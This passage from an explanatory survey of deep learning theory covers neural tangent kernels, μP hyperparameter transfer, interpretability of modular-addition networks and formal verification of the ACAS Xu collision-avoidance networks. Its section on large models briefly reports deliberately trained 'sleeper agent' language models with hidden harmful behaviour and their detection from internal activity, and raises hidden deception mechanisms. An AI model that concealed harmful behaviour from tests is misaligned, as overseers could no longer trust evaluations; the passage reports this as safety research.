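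K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a correction made for one input changes the network's output for another. The equation holds for a network of any width, but K normally depends on the weights and so changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a function that one can calculate in advance and that stays the same throughout training. In the small example, K starts at 2 and ends at 2√(1 + 1/n), which is 2.24 for four units and 2.0001 for 10,000.

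Once K is fixed, the equation is linear and has a solution. Let **K** be the table of K for every pair of training examples, and **y** the list of targets. If the outputs start at zero, then at time t the outputs for the training examples are

**f**(t) = (1 − e^(−η**K**t))**y**,

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. At the end of training, the output for a new input x is

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼK(x, xⱼ), where **Kc** = **y**.

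This is kernel regression, which statisticians used long before anyone applied it to wide networks. Suppose two training examples each have a similarity of 2 to themselves and 1 to each other, and their targets are 3 and 0. The coefficients must satisfy 2c₁ + c₂ = 3 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 0, so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1. For a new input with similarities of 1.5 and 1 to these examples, the trained network's output is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which can be calculated without training the network.

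In the same example, the two outputs are 2.37 and 0.48 when ηt is 1. Their sum is 95% of the way to its target, but their difference is only 63% of the way. As in a deep linear network, the network learns the stronger pattern first, but here both patterns start improving immediately, with no plateau.

Training in this limit is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If **K** has only positive eigenvalues, the training error falls to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs of equal length, provided the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinear function is not a polynomial. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) ranks this theory among the most successful tools for analysing neural networks. But the guarantee applies to any targets, including random labels, so it doesn't explain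 why networks do well on new data.

Real networks have finite width, so Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how quickly networks approach the limit as their width n grows. They trained networks with three middle layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n in the first and last layers and 1/n in the layers between them. They also compared real networks with their linearised versions and found close agreement, even for one architecture in practical use. Their formulas give the average answer and its spread over random starting weights, so a researcher can predict how a collection of networks will behave without training any of them. The main computational burden is the table **K**, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images.

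### The price of standing still

In the small example with 10,000 units, each middle unit's response to the input changes by only half a percent during training. These responses are the network's features, and in an image network they are supposed to develop into detectors for edges, fur or wheels. In the infinitely wide limit, the features keep their random initial values, and training only finds a good way to combine them.

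Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training and showed that it doesn't require great width. Multiplying a network's output by a large number α has the same effect, because the weights then have to move only about 1/α as far. The small example divides by only √n, so widening the network also produces lazy training, even if no one intends it.

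They then made a standard image network lazy by raising α from 1 to 10 million. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the random-label experiment, dropped and then levelled off. They also tested wider networks. A wide ResNet, a common type of image network, got 91.0% of the test images right with normal training and 56.7% when linearised. A wide VGG-11, an older type, got 89.7% and 61.7%. Both linearised networks did worse than two older linear methods that learn no features, which had reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

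The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by frozen features. The linearised ResNet classified only 55.0% of its training images correctly, although a lazy network of that size should eventually fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned problem, in which some patterns take an extremely long time to learn. Another group had reached 77.4% with a linearised network designed to avoid this. The normal ResNet still scored more than 13 points higher, so lazy training can't be the main reason image networks work.

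In a smaller experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated data with a "teacher" network of three middle units, then trained a larger "student" network on them. When the student started with small weights, they turned during training until they pointed in the teacher's three directions. A student with large starting weights was lazy. It fitted the training data while its weights barely moved, and it did worse on new data.

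Lazy training may still describe some useful cases. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further for a particular job) is close to linear in the weights.

### Another way to reach infinity

Chizat and colleagues' explanation also suggests that a wide network can keep learning features if its output is scaled down. In the small example, dividing the output by n instead of √n makes the weights move further. By the time the output reaches 1, half of the incoming weights have grown by 55% and the rest have shrunk by 36%, whether the network has four units or 10,000. The learning rate has to rise with the width to keep training at the same speed. The kernel grows by 41%, so the solution for a fixed K no longer applies.

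Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that this works for networks of any depth. They considered every way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates by a power of the width. Some make the outputs blow up and others prevent the network from learning. Each of the rest leads either to a limit in which features change or to a kernel limit, but not both. The standard settings lead to a kernel limit when the learning rate is reduced enough to keep training stable. Yang and Hu proposed different settings, the maximal update parametrisation or μP, in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up.

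They compared the two limits on Word2Vec, a method that represents each word by a list of numbers learned from text. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states stayed essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, the cities separated from the states, and finite networks came closer to this result as they got wider. The feature-learning limit also did better than finite networks at analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?"

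Researchers can calculate the feature-learning limit exactly, but only one training step at a time. The calculation tracks the distribution of values across each layer's units rather than the individual units. This limit has no equivalent of the short kernel formula, which gives the finished network directly.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

In practice, this work helps people choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. A bad choice can ruin a training run, and the largest models are too expensive to train repeatedly with different settings.

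Under the standard settings, the best learning rate for a small model can be wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why with a linear network of n middle units. The incoming weights **U** start with a typical size of 1 and the outgoing weights **V** with a typical size of 1/√n, which gives the output a reasonable size. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, **U** becomes **U** + θ**V** and **V** becomes **V** + θ**U**, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ**U**·**U**, which is about θn because **U**·**U** adds up n squares with an average of 1. For the same θ, this term is about 100θ in a network with 100 units and 10,000θ in one with 10,000.

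μP starts **V** at a typical size of 1/n, divides its learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of **U** by n. The troublesome term becomes θ**U**·**U**/n, which is about θ at any width. A learning rate that suits a narrow network should then also suit a wide one.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under standard settings shifted by about a factor of ten as the width increased from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very poorly for the widest. Under μP, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

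The method also worked on language models. Settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights were copied to one the size of BERT-large, with 350 million, which then beat the published BERT-large results. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a model with 40 million weights were copied to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. That tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. Tuning the large models directly would have taken too much compute, so both comparisons are with published results.

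Weight decay and dropout are among the settings that don't transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on the size of the model and the data. Only experiments support transfer between different depths, batch sizes and training times. Even for width, the theory describes networks approaching infinite size and doesn't explain why the best settings stabilise at the modest widths people use. Simon and colleagues point out this gap and cite work from 2024 and 2025 that has begun to close it.

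They compare hyperparameter transfer to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent. Calculating the path of turbulent water is extremely hard, but engineers often don't need to.

### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues gathered results like these into an argument that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, named by analogy with the branches of physics. They offer five lines of evidence:

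1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear and linearised ones.
2. Networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width.
3. Some overall measurements of real networks follow simple laws.
4. Theory can separate hyperparameters from each other and explain what they do.
5. Very different networks often behave alike.

Scaling laws are one example of the third. Another involves the earlier rule that the greatest curvature must stay below 2 divided by the step size. When researchers train ordinary networks on all their data at every step, the curvature rises to about that limit, where the classical guarantee ends, and stays there. With a step size of 0.02, it would settle near 100. Theorists can explain why training doesn't diverge. The weights start to oscillate, and on a curved surface the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions. Theorists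 can't yet show mathematically why the curvature rises, except in simple cases such as deep linear networks.

For the fifth line, Simon and colleagues describe image generators that have different designs but produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different data, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text, can also develop similar internal features, although how similar they look depends on the measure used.

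The lines of evidence differ in strength. The third and fifth consist largely of regularities that still need a theory, so they make a theory more likely without supplying one. The exact solutions in the first line are real mathematics, but they describe networks that lack something important. The fourth line is the strongest, because a calculation about infinitely wide networks produced advice that worked when people tested it on models with billions of weights. Several of the authors helped produce the results they cite, including Arthur Jacot, who co-discovered the neural tangent kernel.

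Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and linearised networks are nonlinear only in their data. Theorists have solved a few cases that are nonlinear in both, such as networks with one middle layer whose units square their inputs, but the paper says that "no unified framework has emerged". Infinite depth is less settled than infinite width. Depending on how much each layer contributes, very deep networks approach one of two limits that lead to different solutions, and it isn't clear which one matters more.

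Much of the programme also depends on what Simon and colleagues call the discretisation hypothesis, the belief that a real network is a rough version of an infinite one, much as a weather forecast on a grid is a rough version of the continuous atmosphere. If so, the main benefit of finite size is that it saves money. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, but Simon and colleagues explain that a general benefit from finite size that one can't get in any other way would refute it.

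### Objections and outside responses

Some critics point out that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually take decades to develop, and that the most interesting behaviour appeared only recently, as networks grew. Far more people are also working on the problem now. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they aren't evidence that the search will succeed.

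A second objection is that language models are far too complicated to understand from first principles. Proponents accept that understanding them will take a long time and hope for "local theories" of particular components in the meantime. Hyperparameter transfer is a good example, because it works without any account of what a language model has learned.

Others say that the field needs a theory of data instead, while Simon and colleagues think it needs both. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of their paper, gives an example that shows how far the field is from a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but the commenter saw no clear principled way to work this out in advance, given only a way to score answers on each task. A network trained on one task may do well on another because of this kind of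 similarity, and neither solvable model predicts it without information about the data.

The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that progress will probably come from people working with AI for some time, and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, mainly because the reviewer doubts that current work is as useful as they believe. They say in their introduction that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice, which gives that doubt some support.

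A complete learning mechanics might predict how fast a network will learn and how often it will be wrong, but it wouldn't explain why the network called a particular photograph a dog. Simon and colleagues think that ideas like "dog" are too hard to express in mathematics for such a theory to handle. They leave these questions to mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of individual trained networks, which they compare to biology and describe as still largely qualitative.

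## The modular addition network: recovering a formula from trained weights

An account of how a network recognises dogs is hard to check, because nobody has a correct method of dog recognition to compare it with. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability have therefore studied networks trained on arithmetic, where people know the right answers and several ways to reach them. In one well-known case, they found that a network had learned to add using sines and cosines.

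### Addition on a clock

Three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), because dividing 10 + 3 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113 instead of 12, so 70 + 60 gives 17. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It had one layer, with 512 ordinary units and four attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5.

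The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed improvement in 2022 and named it grokking. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that it occurred only in transformers, until others found it in simpler networks.

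### Waves that agree on one answer

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

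Finally, it scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. The network adds up these scores for all its frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A smaller version, with 7 in place of 113, shows why this works. The sum 5 + 4 is 9, so the right answer is 2. For k = 1, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or −0.22. This is the cosine for 9 and also for 2, because 9 steps round a circle of 7 end in the same place as 2 steps. The circle therefore takes care of the remainder. The scores are:

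| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each wave gives a fairly high score of 0.62 to two wrong answers, but it is a different two for each wave, so only the right answer gets a high score from all three.

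There are 56 different frequencies for 113 numbers, and the trained network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Taking the waves out

This account might have fit the weights by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by changing parts of the network and measuring the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

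| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the units' output | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. These tests are much stronger evidence than a good fit, because they show that the network depends on these waves and hardly anything else. The account is still incomplete, because the five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores and 79 of the units did not fit a single frequency well.

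The researchers then looked for the same waves in earlier snapshots of the network. They found no sign of them in the first 1,400 passes, when the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's answers on the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, although its test performance barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only after this gradual change, when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

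This explains the jump but doesn't predict it. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they had no theory of when the jump would happen, whereas the solution for deep linear networks gives the length of each plateau. The role of weight decay is also unclear. Their networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation, but simpler networks have grokked without any.

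### Weights from a formula

Those simpler networks come from Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, who also found a formula for the weights. The network has one middle layer, and each unit squares the sum of its inputs. For unit k, the incoming weights are cos(2πka/p + φ) for the first number and cos(2πkb/p + ψ) for the second, where φ and ψ are random shifts that differ from unit to unit. Squaring works because

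(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The fourth term is a wave in a + b, which is what the task requires. The weight from the unit to answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). Multiplying the fourth term by this weight produces a wave in a + b − c in which the shifts cancel, so every unit's wave peaks at the right answer. Every other term still contains a random shift, and these terms roughly cancel when summed over many units.

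This is a true solution formula, which gives the weights for any p without data or training. It is approximate, but its accuracy increases with the number of units and reaches 100% with enough of them. When Gromov trained the same kind of network by gradient descent, the weights came out close to the formula. The trained networks were slightly more accurate because training produced better shifts than random selection does.

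The formula also works for sums such as a² + b², and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of more than two numbers. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although the same network can learn it. Neither this network nor a transformer learned a³ + ab² + b, even when trained on more than 90% of all pairs. Gromov didn't know how to predict which tasks a network would learn.

### Clocks and pizzas

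Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn modular addition in different ways. They trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. The standard one used the Clock, their name for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other, whose attention they fixed so that it could not vary with the input, used a different method, the Pizza.

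The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both give 4, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre to 2. The sum 7 + 9 also gives 4, but its midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, towards 8. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and the network has to determine which pair contains the midpoint.

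The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so someone looking only at the first layer could easily confuse them. Their scores differ because the Pizza's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When the researchers isolated individual circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A formula can therefore fit fairly well and still describe the wrong algorithm. Other networks used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated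 curves.

Researchers have had to revise their explanations of how neural networks perform group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes these revisions. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

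### From an explanation to a proof

A good explanation of a network should let us prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Modular addition hardly needs such a proof, since a computer can try all 12,769 pairs in moments. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

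The networks gave each number more than three times as much attention as they gave the number just below it, then copied the number that received the most. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time. Measuring this accuracy by trying every sequence took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network.

A shorter proof used only a rough understanding of how the network's parts fit together. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get a sequence such as 10, 20, 50, 30 right if it gets a set of simpler sequences right. These simpler sequences, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, have the same largest and last numbers but contain at most three different numbers. Checking only the simple sequences cut the work to about 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that used the whole explanation took only about 2 million operations, but the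 best of them guaranteed just 70.2%, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

The guarantees got weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but if nothing is known about the signs, the proof has to allow for 100. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up, so more effort may not solve this problem.

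Testing is still a better way to measure how accurate these networks are than this method. A test on 10,000 random sequences could typically guarantee an accuracy of about 98.7%, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty. The proofs are more useful for judging explanations. Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends the method as a test of both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs.

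### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to people who hope to understand large ones completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

Under ARC's demanding definition, an explanation must be a calculation that starts from the weights and works out the network's accuracy without sampling its answers. One network with 10 parameters takes two numbers and must identify the smaller. ARC showed that the network's output consists of six linear pieces. In four of them the network is always right, and in the other two it compares the numbers using weights that match to about one part in 2,000. It therefore goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. The calculated error rate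 is about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon becomes impractical. The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers in turn and finds the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 units do. Some of them track the largest number seen so far with one position left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second largest. For the numbers 3, 9 and 7, leaving out each position in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9.

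ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, but it needed 22 units, and most of the trained network's units matched none of them. The other 11 units have too many strong connections to separate in the same way. ARC has asked other researchers for a method that uses the network's weights to estimate its accuracy as closely as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Random sampling is hard to beat because 1,000 random sequences are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

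ARC's standard applies to anyone who wants an explanation to replace testing. No one has met it for the 432-parameter network, although large language models can easily do the same task. The partial account might still be useful to an engineer who wanted to repair the network, since people often understand how a machine works without being able to calculate its failure rate.

### Large models

Researchers can't examine every weight in a model with billions of them, so they look for particular features and mechanisms. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity, breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. By mid-2024 this worked on models with billions of parameters. Researchers can then use another language model to propose what a feature represents, based on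 the texts that activate it, and test the proposal by using it to predict the feature's activity on new text.

Some of these methods have found things that ordinary tests missed. In 2024 researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", language models with harmful behaviour that standard tests of their answers did not reveal. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' internal activity. Barez and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which internal features sometimes indicated that a model was becoming misaligned before behavioural tests did. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a suitable pattern to its internal activity, which is good evidence that the pattern has an effect.

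The evidence is much weaker when researchers find nothing. Nanda and colleagues could delete almost everything their explanation left out, and their network improved. In a large model, however, most of the computation remains unexplained, and a harmful mechanism could be in the part nobody has examined. The sparse autoencoder adds another uncertainty. It can reproduce the model's activity by a different calculation, just as the Clock and the Pizza reach the same answers by different calculations, so some features may exist only in the autoencoder.

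More thorough methods also require a lot of computing. Training one kind of replacement network that traces features across layers can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models have far more parameters. Methods that need less computing give less detail and can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Leo Gao defends aiming to understand models completely, but accepts that current tools fall far short of this. Critics think the aim may be impractical, and that partial understanding combined with good behavioural safeguards could be enough. Barez and colleagues, many of whom work on interpretability, call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They describe interpretability as one layer of defence and not "a standalone guarantee of safety". They advise stating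 exactly what a search covered. A safety team might report that it found no mechanism for deception among the 10% of components that seemed most relevant, but it should not conclude that the model has none.

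## The aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proving what a trained network will do

The proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers started from an explanation of how the networks worked. Other researchers, who want to use networks where a wrong answer could kill someone, try to prove facts about them without explaining how they work. Their standard test case is a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

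### A table too big for the aircraft

The horizontal advice from the system, ACAS Xu, depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

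The designers treated each encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results and calculated a score for every advisory in every state, which produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the designers reduced the table by a factor of 180, but it still had 120 million states with five scores each and took up more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. To run on older equipment, the table had to shrink to less than about 120 MB.

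A linear formula was useless because its typical error was as large as the spread of the scores themselves. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. Neural networks worked, and took up 2.4 MB. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to vertical conflict. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six middle layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each advisory. Each has 13,305 weights and thresholds, for a total of about 600,000, compared with 600 million numbers in the table.

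The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error in the network's estimates can swap them. An early version trained with the usual squared error gave the table's advisory in only 72–74% of the states that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised the agreement to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, probably because it smoothed out jumps between neighbouring entries.

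A network that performs well on average can still give dangerous advice in some states. For any measured state, the table returns the advice stored for the nearest listed state, so checking every entry covers every possible answer. A network calculates a separate answer for each state in between, and there are too many of these to check one by one. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a network.

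### Small changes that add up

Their concern came partly from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to them in 2013 with photographs that networks misclassified after changes too small for a person to notice.

Arithmetic shows how this can happen. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by either 0.1 or −0.1. If every value changes by 1/255 of the full range in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If every change goes in the direction that raises the score, it rises by 1.2.

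A network is not linear, but its gradient gives the direction in which to change each input, so an attacker can use much the same procedure that trained it. A test on ordinary photographs, or on photographs with random noise, is very unlikely to include the combination of changes that makes the network fail. Aircraft sensor readings also contain errors, and an unlucky combination of them can occur without an attack.

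### A proof by cases

To rule out such inputs, one first writes the desired property as a formula. Take a network with one input x and two units:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called a ReLU, and the ACAS Xu networks use it too. Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 3. A verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, looks for a counterexample, which is an x in that range that makes y greater than 1.5. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in that range.

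The quickest method is interval arithmetic. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 3. The second unit receives a number between −2 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. Their difference, y, therefore lies between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they combine the first unit's highest output, which occurs at x = 3, with the second unit's lowest, which occurs only when x is 1 or less. In a network with many layers, this looseness builds up.

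Splitting the problem according to which units are on removes it:

- If both units are off, x is at most 0 and y = 0.
- If only the first is on, x is between 0 and 1 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If both are on, x is at least 1 and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.
- The second can't be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both above 1 and below 0.

So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds. The network is linear within each case, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the exact maximum even with thousands of variables. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

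Katz and colleagues proved that no method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. Their proof uses ReLUs to express logical conditions. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. Enough of these pieces can be combined into a network that can produce a certain output exactly when a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, as Blum and Rivest had shown for training.

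### What Reluplex proved

The solver, Reluplex, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that starts with a guess and repairs one violated condition at a time. Reluplex treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent.

In one of their examples, a network adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the solver checks whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a total of at least 0.5. All the variables start at 0. The solver raises the total to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to match. That unit's input must then also be 0.5, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, for which its output of 0 is already correct. The solver has found a suitable x without considering any cases separately.

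Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
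| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 network | – |
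| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in 1 network | 11 hours |
| Three other tests of consistent advice in a particular region | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The two properties were violated for different reasons. In the weak left turn case, the network contradicted the table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable because the property was too strict. The system is strongly biased toward repeating its previous advice, so after advising a turn it may rate "clear of conflict" poorly even when the intruder is far away.

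Katz and colleagues also tested one network for adversarial examples. A network is δ-locally robust at a point if changing each input by up to δ never changes its advice. At one of five arbitrarily chosen points, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 per input that altered the advice, and proved that no change of 0.025 or less could do so. At another, Reluplex took four hours to prove that changes of up to 0.1 never altered the advice. These results apply only near the tested points. Proving robustness everywhere requires comparing two copies of the network, which they managed only for small networks.

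### From days to two minutes

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Verifiers now get 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

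Much of the improvement comes from better bounds. Instead of giving each unit a fixed interval, the leading verifiers bound its output by straight lines. In the two-unit example, the first unit's output is never above the line 0.75x + 0.75 when x is between −1 and 3. The second unit's output is never below α(x − 1), for any slope α from 0 to 1. Therefore

y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − α(x − 1).

With α = 0 this gives an upper limit of 3, the same as interval arithmetic. With α = 0.75 the x terms cancel and the limit is 1.5, which proves the property without splitting. The verifier can look for a good α with gradient methods like those used in training. It doesn't have to find the best α, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. If the best bound it finds is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and tries again on each part. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once.

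α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won in 2025. It solved 2,575 tasks in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. It won again in 2026, when the main part had 3,373 tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

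The networks in the competition range from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and its easiest tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. Some networks with up to 67 million weights have just two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces and check each one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

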